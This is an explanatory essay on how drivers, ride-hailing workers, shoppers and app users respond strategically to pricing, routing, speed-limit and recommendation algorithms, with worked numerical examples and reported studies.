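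The winter trial gave the steadiest results, but its numbers are hard to interpret. The researchers expected the new table to raise the average toll by about 15%, but the toll rose by 39%. Since the toll still depended on density, anything that made the lane denser that winter would also have raised it. Density is also a poor measure of demand, because it rises when cars slow down. Use of the lane barely changed, going from 817 to 821 vehicles an hour and from 20.9% to 21.0% of all traffic. Nearly half of the net rise in density comes from subtracting the control period's 6% fall, which was not statistically significant. On I-35W, tolls in the control period were 69% higher than a year earlier under an identical table, because the lane had become busier.

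A rough check is also possible without further data. Over the middle of the table, the toll rises by about 2% for each 1% rise in density. If the elasticity were 0.8, a 1% rise in density would raise the toll by 2%, and the higher toll would attract 1.6% more cars, which would raise it again. The toll would then reach its $8 limit on any busy morning. But it averaged less than $3 in every rush-hour period, and traffic in the lanes seldom broke down. It is therefore hard to believe that drivers respond to the toll with an elasticity above about one half.

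### The same question in Washington State

Tolls that follow traffic make these comparisons unreliable. The toll rises as drivers fill the lane, and because a rush hour builds gradually, the lane is usually still filling three minutes later. The records will therefore show higher tolls followed by more cars, even if every driver hates paying.

Gross (2018), in *Behavioral Responses to Congestion Pricing*, raised this objection to the Minnesota study and tried to avoid the problem in a study of State Route 167 near Seattle. A jam further along that road can raise the toll at an entrance where traffic has not changed. Gross used these increases to separate the effect of the toll from that of traffic at the entrance, and also accounted for the lane's expected time savings and reliability. Gross estimated that a 1% higher toll reduced use of the lane by 0.16% to 0.21%. If some drivers knew about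 the jam from the radio or a phone, they had an extra reason to pay, so the toll itself probably deters drivers somewhat more than this estimate suggests.

Holding the expected saving fixed answers Beggs's question, but a highway operator needs to know drivers' whole response to a higher toll, including whatever they infer from the new price. Cook and Li (2024), in *Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?*, measured this response on Interstate 405, also near Seattle, using 2019 data. The software calculates an exact toll and then rounds it to the nearest 25 cents. Drivers see $3.00 if the exact toll is $3.12 and $3.25 if it is $3.13, although traffic is almost the same in both cases. When the toll rounded up instead of down, about 1.5 fewer drivers paid to enter in each five-minute period. Cook and Li report this as about 6% of the average, but it is nearly 9% of the 17.2 trips they give as the average.

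Drivers cannot see whether the software rounded the toll up or down. The result therefore includes any drivers who took $3.25 as evidence of a worse jam, and the extra 25 cents still deterred more drivers than it attracted. The time saved by using the lane did not jump at the rounding point, so a real difference in traffic does not explain the drop in use.

The same records show that, as in Minnesota, more drivers pay when tolls are higher, away from the rounding points. Cook and Li's figures for crashes help explain why. A crash in the free lanes raised the time saved in the toll lane by about 1.1 minutes and the toll by 72 cents, and about one more driver paid in each five-minute period. Someone who saw only the toll and the number of paying drivers would conclude that the higher price had attracted more drivers.

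The finding that higher tolls deter drivers holds up. Some drivers may well read a toll as information, and the effect could be larger in Minnesota, where no sign gave travel times, than on I-405, where some entrances had one. But the Minnesota trials don't show that this information affected drivers more than the price did. In the thesis version of the study, also called *HOT or Not*, Janson (2013) simulated drivers' choice of lane. Use of the toll lane rose with the toll at low prices, where higher tolls came with larger time savings, and fell at high prices. Lane use could therefore rise with the toll on a road where the price itself still deters drivers.

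The mistake would matter more for a learned controller than for Minnesota's table, because engineers who fitted a pricing model to raw toll records could easily produce one that raises the toll to fill an empty lane.

### Speed limits that follow drivers' speeds

Learned controllers on Interstate 24 near Nashville also show drivers speed limits that depend on traffic. These limits affected 55 million trips in their first year, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*. Each controller uses local traffic readings and the limit that the next sign downstream is about to show. The controllers therefore choose in order, starting furthest downstream, and a low limit at the back of a queue can spread upstream towards approaching drivers.

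Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, give the score that the team used in training:

score = 0.2 × A + 0.3 × S + 0.5 × M

A is −10 if traffic at the sign is moving at 35 miles per hour or less and the sign shows anything other than 30, and 0 otherwise. S rewards a controller for lowering the limit in steps of 10 and penalises larger steps, so a drop of 20 from one sign to the next loses 4 points before weighting. M rises from 0 to 1 as the measured speed of traffic goes from 0 to 70, and no term counts crashes. After weighting, a controller loses 2 points for failing to show 30 in slow traffic, four times the most it can earn from fast traffic.

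In simulation, speeds varied 63% less under this policy than with no control. But the simulated drivers mainly responded to a sign by either obeying it or not, and only 5% of them obeyed in training. Even if almost no real drivers obey the limit, the signs could prevent crashes if enough drivers infer a queue ahead and slow down somewhat.

The operators in Nashville's traffic management centre required posted limits to stay close to actual speeds so that they could explain the limits to motorists. Zhang and colleagues note that this ruled out "more exotic wave dissipation designs", which might slow traffic early to stop a jam from forming. A rule enforces the requirement when the policy selects 30 or 70, the lowest and highest limits. It replaces 30 with the measured speed rounded up to the next multiple of 10, but never more than 10 above the next sign downstream. On a crowded road, it also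 replaces 70 with the rounded speed. It leaves 40, 50 and 60 unchanged, though other safety rules may still change them.

Suppose the policy chooses 30 for a sign while traffic is moving at 43 and the next sign shows 40. The first sign will show 50, but it would have shown 30 if drivers had slowed to 28. Drivers who ignore a low limit can therefore raise it together without knowing it. At signs with the usual 70-mile-per-hour maximum, the rule changed only 1% to 2% of all decisions in the first six months. In rush hours it changed 5% of decisions for traffic towards Nashville and 12% for traffic in the other direction.

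This makes compliance awkward to measure. Gu and Han (2025) assessed the corridor for the state in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, and a U.S. Department of Transportation summary of the project (2026) lists compliance with the variable limits among the measures. On this road, the compliance rate could improve because drivers slowed down or because the rule raised the limit to match their speed. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare drivers' speeds with the limit the policy chose before the rule changed it.

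Measurements from a different system suggest that drivers' behaviour changes little. Virginia switched on variable speed limits on a stretch of Interstate 95 in June 2022. According to VDOT, the state's transport department, at one of the posted speeds the share of drivers more than 5 miles per hour over the limit fell from 28.7% to 26.3% after the change, and the share more than 10 over fell from 4.8% to 4.4%.

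The Nashville signs give drivers good information about the traffic ahead. Zhang and colleagues checked them against camera data from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, using the cameras that had tracked the earlier 100-car test on the same road. When traffic between two signs fell below 30 miles per hour, the first sign had shown 30 in 88.6% of cases. When a sign showed 30, traffic ahead stayed above 40 only 1.6% of the time. The controllers also reacted to unexpected jams within about a minute on average, whereas records in the traffic centre began more than nine minutes after the jam did. Some staff there now use the signs as information too, taking a low limit at an odd hour as a hint to check the cameras for a crash.

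When the team judged the warnings using the same roadside radar that the controllers rely on, the success rate was 98% instead of 88.6%. The radar averages speeds over time and across lanes, so the test missed the same short slowdowns as the controllers. The team also ran the older rule-based algorithm on traffic from the same mornings, and it gave correct warnings in 74.4% of cases. But the signs showed only the learned limits, so the old algorithm was judged on traffic that had responded to its replacement. Drivers might have produced different slowdowns if they had seen the old limits.

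### Fewer crashes or a different count

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that the system reduced the crash rate by 26%. They compared the year before the signs came on, in June 2023, with the year after. They grouped crashes by whether the nearest sign was "active", meaning that it showed a limit below the maximum of 70, because a sign showing the maximum gives drivers no warning.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
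|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest sign active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Nearest sign inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier one | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

No row shows a fall of 26%. The figure seems to come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise, on the assumption that crashes near active signs would otherwise have risen as the others did. The more usual method, dividing one ratio by the other, gives 24%. The total number of crashes hardly changed while traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5%.

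The division into active and inactive periods is also uncertain. The earlier year had no signs, so the team ran old sensor data through the algorithm to work out when they would have been active. For the later year, it used the real logs. If the real signs showed their maximum slightly more often than this reconstruction implied, because of delays or faults for example, some crashes would move from the first row to the second without any change in safety. The first row fell by 2.6 crashes a month and the second rose by 2.9. Such an error would produce this pattern, but so would a useful warning system on a road that was becoming busier.

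Drivers may have adapted too. Someone who has learned that the signs nearly always warn of a queue could pay less attention when they show 70, even though the signs miss about one slowdown in nine. That would add crashes to the second row, but these figures cannot distinguish this effect from that of heavier traffic.

The rule-based algorithm set the speed limits for most of the later year, until 8 March 2024, and the learned controllers set them for only the last 15 weeks or so. Tennessee was also changing the road in other ways. The U.S. Department of Transportation lists ramp extensions, emergency pull-offs, new traffic signals, message signs and lane-control signs among the work on the corridor between 2018 and 2025. A before-and-after comparison includes the effects of all these changes in its estimate of the signs' effect.

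Chance could also explain the drop in crashes near active signs, from about 221 to 190 over a year, since counts of that size can easily vary by that much. The drop in secondary crashes, from about 86 to 43, is too large to be explained by chance. It is the best evidence that the signs help, because drivers approaching an earlier crash are the people a warning should reach.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) reports a later, more modest result, a 14% reduction in crashes based on a year and a half of data. That figure is plausible given results from hand-written systems, such as the 18% fall in injury crashes in Belgium that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*. But the 14%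 figure too comes from a before-and-after comparison, and it does not isolate what learning added.

### A side road through a town

Signs show every passing driver the same number, while a navigation app can send drivers on different routes. Drivers who follow the app's advice change which route is fastest.

Suppose 1,000 drivers are heading home on a main road. If x of them turn off onto a side road through a town, the side road takes 10 + x/50 minutes and the main road takes 30 − x/100 minutes.

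| Drivers who turn off | Side road (minutes) | Main road (minutes) | Average for all drivers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 12 | 29 | 27.3 |
| 333 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 23.3 |
| 500 | 20 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 667 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

According to records from before the app existed, the side road is 20 minutes faster. A trial with 100 users would nearly confirm this, since they would get home 17 minutes before everyone else. But if all 1,000 drivers then took the advice, the side road would be 10 minutes slower than the main road. An app that recommended whichever road had been faster the day before would make everyone switch roads each day, and the drive would always take them 30 minutes, as it did when they all used the main road.

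The two roads take equally long when 10 + x/50 = 30 − x/100, which puts 667 drivers on the side road and gives everyone a 23.3-minute trip. If the app predicts this and the drivers split accordingly, the prediction comes true, and no driver can gain by switching. Grunberg and Modigliani proved in 1954 that such self-fulfilling forecasts can exist. Drivers as a group would do best if only 500 took the side road, which would bring the average down to 22.5 minutes. Each driver beyond the 500th gets home sooner but delays the others by more in total than that driver saves.

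Neither formula includes the residents of the side road. An app company that tracked travel times would see the average fall from 30 minutes to 23.3 and count this as a success, even though 667 more cars would pass people's houses. If each of those cars harmed the residents, taken together, as much as 6 extra minutes of travel harms a driver, the best number to divert would be 400. Drivers would still settle at 667, because nothing in the app or on the road charges them for the noise, the fumes or the danger to children crossing the street.

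In January 2018 Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, closed most of its side streets to through traffic during rush hours. Its officials blamed navigation apps for the traffic. A judge struck the rules down later that year, and the town replaced them with narrower ones. A closure affects the app's data as well as drivers' choices, because routing software stops recommending a street that it has marked as closed. Leonia's decision is evidence of how strongly the town objected, but it doesn't show how much traffic the apps had added, since commuters were looking for ways around the queue for that bridge long before they had smartphones.

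### False traffic reports

Residents can also distort the app's data. In 2016 the Washington Post reported that people in Takoma Park, Maryland, had been sending Waze false reports of crashes and other obstructions on their streets, hoping to keep commuters away. Waze relies partly on its users for such reports. These residents were responding strategically to the app, though they may never have used it for directions.

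Others have faked the location data that apps use to measure speed. In 2014, students at the Technion in Israel wrote a program that created fake Waze users and had them report moving slowly along a road, and the app showed a traffic jam. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 real phones in a handcart along a nearly empty street in Berlin, and Google Maps marked the street as congested. Both were demonstrations that the trick worked at the time, and they aren't evidence that many residents have used it.

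In the example above, a convincing lie would be surprisingly harmless to drivers. If residents persuade the app that the side road has a 10-minute delay, it balances the roads when 20 + x/50 = 30 − x/100, and sends 333 drivers through the town instead of 667. Drivers' average time stays at 23.3 minutes. A false delay of 5 minutes would shorten it to 22.5 minutes, because it would work like a toll that discouraged 167 drivers from turning off.

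The residents would find the lie hard to keep up, though. The app would predict 26.7 minutes for the side road, but the 333 drivers still using it would take only 16.7. Their phones would send those times to the app within one rush hour, and the residents would have to start again the next day.

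## Workers and buyers who change what a pricing algorithm sees

Ride-hailing drivers can distort an algorithm's data without sending a false report. A driver who switches off the app but stays in the airport car park drops out of the count of available drivers, just like one who has gone home. If enough drivers do this together, the fare goes up.

### How surge pricing works

According to Uber's *How surge pricing works*, fares rise in one of the company's small zones when ride requests outnumber available drivers. Drivers see the zone coloured on their maps, from light orange for a small surge to dark red for a large one. Some riders pay the higher fare, and others wait a few minutes to see if it drops. Drivers may log in or head for the zone. The surge ends once there are enough drivers for the remaining requests.

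Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, write the fare as

fare = base cost + surge fee(D, S)

The price of a trip depends on a base cost, set by time and distance, and on rider demand and the supply of drivers. Riders control demand and drivers control supply, so either group can change the price without knowing the formula.

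Uber drivers respond to the coloured map that shows them surge prices. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* used an outage that hid the map from some drivers in ten cities, and found that the map explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to wait for work. Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, in *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, report that riders leaving a sold-out New York concert waited 2.6 minutes on average with surge pricing working. When surge pricing failed one New Year's Eve, waits reached 8 minutes and a quarter of requests went unfulfilled. The two nights were very different, so the comparison is rough.

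### Drivers who log off together

Mareike Möhlmann, Ola Henfridsson and Lior Zalmanson, from Warwick Business School and New York University, interviewed Uber drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts on UberPeople.net, a drivers' forum. In 2017 the University of Warwick published an exchange from the forum in which one driver wrote "Guys stay logged off until surge". Another driver warned that Uber would find out, and the first replied that Uber already knew because it happened every week. Drivers also described accepting the first passenger on a shared UberPOOL trip and then logging off to avoid picking up a second.

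The Washington Examiner's *Disrupting the Disruptors* reports Uber's reply that the behaviour was "neither widespread or permissible" and that it had technical safeguards against it. Uber also called many of the forum comments untrue, according to IBTimes UK's *Uber conspiracy*. The study is good evidence that drivers discussed the tactic and that some said they used it. But a post urging others to log off doesn't show how many did, and the researchers did not measure what happened to fares.

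More specific reports came from Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, in May 2019. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* describes a car park where 120 to 150 drivers waited for the evening rush. Several times a night they all switched off their apps for a minute or two, then turned them back on when the fare had risen far enough. They knew when planes would land, and one driver said they logged off five minutes before. According to *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019), Lyft said it would deactivate drivers who tampered with prices. Uber again said the problem was not widespread.

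Schröder and colleagues then looked for signs of the tactic in fares. Between 31 May and 25 June 2019, they collected about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas, requesting a new price for each route every 2 to 30 seconds. On the route from Reagan National to Washington's Union Station, the surge fee repeatedly rose and fell in the late evening. These changes did not match the number of seats on arriving planes, which the team used as a stand-in for demand. The fee peaked at the same level each time because Uber had capped it after the news reports, but the cap evidently had not stopped the surges.

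The team found similar patterns in other cities, including Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. These patterns are weaker evidence of log-offs, because nobody outside the company could see how many drivers were online. A pricing algorithm can also produce cycles by itself. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) mentions a model in which supply swings without any coordination among drivers, because the platform uses only two prices. Uber's claim that the practice was rare therefore remains hard to check from outside, although some drivers clearly did it.

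### Whether logging off pays

Schröder and colleagues explain the incentive with a game between two drivers. Suppose there are 1.5 customers on average, the base fare is $10, and the surge fee is $12 when no drivers are online. With both drivers online there is no shortage, so the fare is $10. With one online, a third of demand is unmet and the fare is $14. With neither online, the fare is $22. A driver who has logged off can return and take a trip at the raised fare before the algorithm reacts, but a driver who stayed online gets the first customer. The table gives a driver's expected earnings.

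| | Other driver stays online | Other driver logs off |
|---|---|---|
| Driver stays online | $7.50 | $14.00 |
| Driver logs off | $7.00 | $16.50 |

A driver who logs off alone loses 50 cents, but if both drivers log off, their earnings more than double. Each driver's best choice depends on what the other will do, so it helps to be in a car park where everyone can talk. If the maximum surge fee were below $6, staying online would be better whatever the other driver did. If it were above $15, logging off would always be better, and the drivers would not need to agree beforehand.

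If riders will pay any fare, as this example assumes, a low enough cap on the surge fee would solve the problem. But if many riders give up when the fare rises, drivers who cause a large surge risk ending up with no customer. A cap can remove that risk by keeping the surge small. Schröder and colleagues therefore doubt that caps work, and suggest giving riders alternatives such as better public transport.

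Yu and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion for drivers. In their model, the platform changes the fare gradually. Drivers log off when the fare falls below a threshold and return when it reaches a target, and their return starts the fare falling again. This can be an equilibrium, meaning no driver gains by behaving differently if the others don't change. Yet in a market with enough drivers and riders, drivers as a group earn less than they would at the steady fare that serves everyone best. A few get the peak fare, many others take trips as the fare falls, and all spend more time waiting.

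The two models differ mainly in how fast the fare falls once drivers return. In the two-driver game, both drivers can sell at the peak fare, and the drivers at Reagan National also said they locked in the higher fare. Schröder and colleagues recorded fares but not earnings, so their data can't show which model better describes a night at the airport.

Riders who need a car while the drivers are offline suffer most directly, since they may not get one even if they are willing to pay a very high fare. Others pay the peak fare. Yu and colleagues found that riders as a group can still come out ahead, because those who travel may pay less on average over the whole cycle. That average excludes riders who never got a car, and the pricing objective doesn't count them as a loss either. When a rider gives up and leaves, D falls, which brings supply and demand closer to balance and so improves the algorithm's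 measure of success.

Yu and colleagues propose a minimum fare, so that drivers have less reason to wait for a higher one. As a rule of thumb, the platform can prevent lasting cycles by never letting the fare drop below the level at which demand would be twice its normal amount. This requires the platform to know how demand responds to price, and the model assumes the platform also knows drivers' costs and how quickly drivers arrive.

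### Drivers who refuse the wrong trips

A single driver can also take advantage of surge pricing by choosing which trips to accept. In *Driver Surge Pricing*, Garg and Nazerzadeh (2021) analyse how pay should depend on trip length so that drivers have no reason to refuse any trips. They call a payment rule incentive-compatible if a driver who knows every trip's length in advance and can refuse trips without penalty earns the most by accepting them all. Nazerzadeh worked at Uber as well as at a university.

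Their first model has no surges. Requests arrive at random at a constant average rate, and pay is proportional to the length of the trip. This rule is incentive-compatible, meaning that drivers earn the most by accepting every request. Every minute with a passenger pays the same, so a driver who refuses a short trip to hold out for a long one only adds waiting time. The rule stays incentive-compatible if the platform adds a fixed bonus to the pay for each trip, as long as the bonus is no more than a driver would earn by carrying a passenger for as long as the average wait between requests. A larger bonus could make it worthwhile to refuse long trips and collect the bonus more often.

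In the second model, conditions switch at random between normal and surge, and a driver earns the rate in force when the trip began. Uber's older "multiplicative" surge multiplied the whole fare, for example by two. Garg and Nazerzadeh proved that under this scheme drivers can gain by refusing short trips in a surge and long trips in normal periods. The surge may end during a short trip, while a long trip keeps earning the surge rate after the surge has ended. A long trip in a normal period can make the driver miss the next surge.

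Suppose normal pay is 50 cents a minute, surge pay is a dollar a minute, and five minutes of a surge remain. A driver gets a request for a 6-minute trip. Accepting it earns $6, and if the driver then stays busy at the normal rate, the next 26 minutes earn $13, for a total of $19. If the driver refuses and a 30-minute request arrives two minutes later, that trip earns $30 over the same 32 minutes. If nothing arrives before the surge ends, the driver earns $13.50 from the remaining 27 minutes at the normal rate. Refusing therefore earns more on average when the chance of the long request is above one in three.

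Now suppose the platform pays the normal rate plus $9 for any trip that starts in the surge. If short and long trips are equally common, this costs the platform the same on average as doubling the fare. The short trip pays $12 and leads to a total of $25, while the long one pays $24, so the driver has no reason to refuse the short one. Uber calls this kind of fixed bonus additive surge.

The rule that Garg and Nazerzadeh derive is more exact:

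pay = m × τ + z × q(τ)

Here τ is the length of the trip, and q(τ) is the probability that conditions will have switched by the time it ends. The constants m and z differ between normal and surge periods. If normal periods last 60 minutes on average and surges last 15, then for a trip that starts in a surge, q is 31% at 6 minutes, 73% at 30 minutes and 79% at 60 minutes. Because q levels off, the second term is nearly a fixed bonus for all but the shortest trips, so additive surge approximates the full rule well.

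The full rule also pays more per minute for long trips than for short ones in normal periods. It can always make it worthwhile for drivers to accept every surge trip, but not every normal trip. If surges pay far better than normal periods, a driver offered a long normal trip when a surge is likely to start soon will earn more by waiting, however the platform divides normal pay among trips.

The researchers tested the idea on 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers for RideAustin, a non-profit service in Texas that multiplied fares during surges. They matched each driver who took a trip with another who seemed to be free nearby, and compared their earnings over the next 90 minutes. Even when surges were high, drivers who took short trips would often have earned more by refusing them. When the researchers recalculated pay with a fixed bonus instead of a multiplier, the value of short trips in high surges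 rose by about $15 an hour.

That calculation is another replay test. It keeps drivers' choices as they were under the old rule, as Garg and Nazerzadeh acknowledge, so it shows that the bonus would have changed the incentive but not that drivers would have refused fewer trips. The model also follows only one driver and ignores where a trip ends. A fixed bonus isn't always better than multiplying the fare, which works well when a surge lasts most of the day because conditions barely change during a trip.

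When a driver refuses a trip, the rider waits longer and the trip goes to another driver. At the time of the study, many drivers could not see a destination before pickup, so some phoned ahead to ask or cancelled on arrival. Drivers who accept every trip get more of those that selective drivers refused, and earn less. The South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* describes a similar pattern in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, where surge pricing benefited part-time drivers who picked their trips and reduced the earnings of full-time drivers. A platform that checks only whether total pay matches total demand would miss this, because the money moves from one driver to another.

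### What Uber adopted

Uber adopted the approximation, additive surge, and Garg and Nazerzadeh say that their theory informed its design. Uber has not used it everywhere since. In California, Uber at one point replaced dollar amounts with a multiplier that drivers could not see on the map. After about a year, it told drivers that the dollar amounts were coming back. In another notice, Uber announced a change from fixed amounts to multiples of the fare. According to its general guide, drivers may see either, depending on the city.

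Upfront Fares, a newer system that Uber introduced in some US cities in 2021 and planned to extend to more in 2025, makes the distinction less important. Drivers see the fare and the drop-off location before accepting a trip. The fare includes any surge but no longer follows set rates for time and distance, and it can depend on demand at the destination. Uber tells drivers in *More choice on trip requests* that long trips will generally pay less than before and short trips more. Under the theory, pay should shift this way during surges but in nearly the opposite way in normal periods, so Upfront Fares do not simply put the theory into practice. Getting the relative pay of different trips right also matters more under Upfront Fares, because drivers can choose trips more easily.

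### Buyers who misstate who they are

When sellers base prices on customers' characteristics, customers have a reason to change or hide those characteristics. *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (Liu and Sun, 2025) gives several examples. Someone can forge a student card to get a student discount. The travel site Orbitz treated Mac users differently, so they had a reason to disguise their devices. Black homeowners in the United States have asked white friends to pose as the owners of their homes during valuations, and the valuations rose significantly. Although this deceived the valuers, it probably made their valuations more accurate.

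Liu and Sun also cite a finding that racial gaps in mortgage outcomes look 11% to 14% larger when lenders identify applicants' race than when applicants do. They take this as a sign that some applicants misreport their race. But the same difference could arise without misreporting if lenders treat applicants according to the race they perceive them to be.

In their model, pretending to belong to another group has a fixed cost, and buyers do it if the price difference exceeds that cost. If a forged student card costs the equivalent of $3 per purchase, a $5 discount will attract forgers and a $2 discount will not. The seller begins by charging both groups the same price, so nobody gains by lying and the seller can learn how each group's demand responds to price. It then charges the groups different prices but limits the gap.

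The seller's regret is the revenue it loses compared with a seller who knew everyone's demand and true group from the start and followed the same limit on the price gap. Over T buyers, this regret is guaranteed to grow no faster than √T, plus a term for buyers who misjudge the gap. If buyers judge it correctly, serving a hundred times as many of them multiplies the total loss by only about ten, so the loss per buyer falls to a tenth. Liu and Sun proved that no pricing policy can achieve slower growth in this setting. On existing mortgage records, their policy had 31% less regret than a benchmark, but no borrower in those records had responded to the new prices.

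Regret measures only the money the seller loses. An earlier policy achieved the same √T rate even though buyers kept putting effort into disguises that gained them nothing, because regret did not include that wasted effort. Narrowing the price gap avoids the waste, but the seller usually does this partly by raising the lower price, so real students would pay more because other people might pretend to be students.

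### Buyers who can wait

The opening phase works because each of Liu and Sun's buyers responds to the current price and not to later ones. A customer who expects to return has a reason to mislead the seller even while everyone pays the same price. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, describe an old result they call the No Learning Theorem. It concerns a seller who deals repeatedly with one buyer, whose value for the product never changes. The seller knows how likely each possible value is, but not the actual one. If the buyer is strategic and as patient as the seller, no policy of adjusting the price to the buyer's behaviour can earn more than charging the best single price every time.

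Suppose a buyer wants one item a week for ten weeks. There is a 40% chance that the buyer values every item at $20 and a 60% chance that the value is $10. The best fixed price is $10, which earns the seller $100. The seller instead tries $18 in the first week, planning to keep that price if the buyer accepts and drop to $10 if not. If buyers thought only about the current week, this would earn $126 on average, because those who value the item at $20 would accept and pay $180 each over the ten weeks. But such a buyer gains only $20 over ten weeks by accepting, and $90 by refusing once and buying at $10 for nine weeks. Every strategic buyer therefore refuses, and the seller earns $90, which is $10 less than it would have earned by charging $10 from the start.

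In this example, the seller's plan earns more than the fixed price if more than about 28% of the buyers who value the item at $20 don't realize that refusing would save them money. These buyers lose the most, paying $18 for something that better-informed customers get for $10. An objective based on total revenue counts their payments as a success.

Researchers have proved that a seller can learn a good price when buyers care less about the future than the seller does, which is often realistic. A buyer's incentive to hold out for a lower price also depends on whether their choices affect the price they will face later. One shopper among thousands has little reason to refuse a bargain in order to lower next month's price for everyone, but has good reason to refuse it if the shop uses that shopper's purchases to set them a personal price.

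Albert and colleagues also show that pricing is unusual. They consider Stackelberg games in which the side that responds has private information, like the game between a bank and its applicants. They give road tolls and airport security as other examples. They prove that if payoffs are drawn at random, the probability that the first mover can gain by learning approaches 1 as the number of possible opponent types grows. But payoffs in real markets aren't random, so the result doesn't show that learning will work in any particular market.

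### Different prices for the same groceries

Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, bought the pricing software Eversight in 2022 and, from 2023, let ten retail partners test different prices for individual items, according to Quartz. In September 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups ran five experiments with 437 volunteers, who looked up the same products at the same store at the same time and sent in screenshots. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) describes the method. All 437 saw prices that were part of a test, and almost three-quarters of the items had more than one price. The Packer's *Instacart Ends AI-driven Price Experiments After Criticism* reports that some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others did.

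A shopper alone could learn little about these differences, because each volunteer saw one price per item and the pattern became visible only when they combined their screenshots. The differences do not show that Instacart used shoppers' personal data to set their prices, because assigning prices at random would look the same.

The groups published their findings on 9 December 2025, and Instacart ended the tests on 22 December, as Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports. *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, by Consumer Reports, attributes the decision to Consumer Reports' investigation and the public reaction. Customers had changed the company's pricing by complaining, without having to hide their identity or hold out for a discount. The volunteers' screenshots recorded only prices, so they can't show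 whether shoppers also bought less or went elsewhere. The tests were meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay, so a shopper who bought at the higher price without knowing that others saw a lower one would have counted as evidence that the higher price was acceptable.

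## Users and creators who act to shape recommendations

Companies that run feeds, video apps and music services treat clicks, likes and viewing time as evidence of what a user enjoys, much as Instacart's tests treated a purchase as evidence of what a shopper would pay. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes one of China's largest short-video platforms. Like X with its posts, the platform scores each video by combining predictions of how the user will respond, including how long they will watch. Videos start playing automatically, so a user supplies evidence even by swiping one away.

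This method assumes that a user would respond to a video the same way whichever algorithm picked it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, point out that the assumption fails once users realise the company is learning from them. Someone may enjoy a cat video but not click "like" because they expect that would bring them many more cat videos.

One way to model users is to divide them into naive and strategic. A naive user does whatever is most enjoyable at the moment, and so behaves the same way under every algorithm. A strategic user also thinks about future recommendations and will give up some enjoyment now to get better ones later. A strategic user's behavior therefore depends on the algorithm, or on what they believe about it.

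### A listener who skips songs they enjoy

Suppose a listener enjoys 80% of the jazz songs and 40% of the pop songs on a music service. The service plays them 100 songs a month and counts each finished song as a success. If the listener finishes songs from both genres, the service plays 50 of each. If they finish only jazz, it plays 90 jazz songs and 10 pop songs, in case their taste changes.

| Algorithm and behaviour | Jazz played | Pop played | Songs finished |
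|---|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm, listener finishes every song they enjoy | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Old algorithm, listener skips all pop | 90 | 10 | 72 |
| New algorithm, as predicted from the old log | 85 | 15 | 68 |
| New algorithm, once the listener understands it | 85 | 15 | 74 |

A naive listener finishes 40 jazz songs and 20 pop songs. A strategic one skips all the pop, including four songs they would have enjoyed, and finishes 72 jazz songs. The service benefits too, since it wants people to finish songs. Cen and colleagues prove that in a similar model, with horror films and comedies, the platform is never worse off with a strategic user than with a naive one, as long as it keeps the same algorithm.

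The log could mislead the service when it wants to change its algorithm, because it wrongly suggests that this listener dislikes all pop. Suppose the service's engineers consider a new algorithm that always gives a listener's second genre 15 songs in 100, regardless of how many the listener finishes. From the log, they predict that the listener would finish 68 songs, four fewer than now, so they drop the idea. In fact, the listener would no longer have a reason to skip pop songs they like, since finishing one could not bring more pop. The listener would finish 68 jazz songs and 6 pop songs, two more in total than now. A short live trial might not correct the mistake, because a listener who hadn't noticed the change would keep skipping pop.

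Cen and colleagues prove that the same reversal can occur when a platform considers showing less toxic content. Even a platform that predicts its current results perfectly can expect the change to reduce engagement when engagement would actually increase. In a more general version of the model, the prediction can be badly wrong even if the new algorithm is nearly identical to the old one. The proofs show that such cases exist but not how common they are, and assume that users know exactly how the algorithm works.

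### The music-player experiment

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether people act to shape their recommendations. They recruited 750 people online and excluded 93 for technical faults, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour, leaving 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump ahead in it.

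The player drew songs at random from a bank of 196, regardless of what participants did. On a real service, someone who presses "like" more often also gets different songs, so a researcher can't easily tell whether the person or the music has changed. In this experiment, the groups differed only in what the researchers had told them.

The researchers told a random half of the participants that the player would learn their preferences and recommend songs at the end. They told the other half that the study was about the musical taste of the general population. Before the second session, they also gave some participants a hint about how the algorithm learned. One group heard that it would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. A control group was told only to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify.

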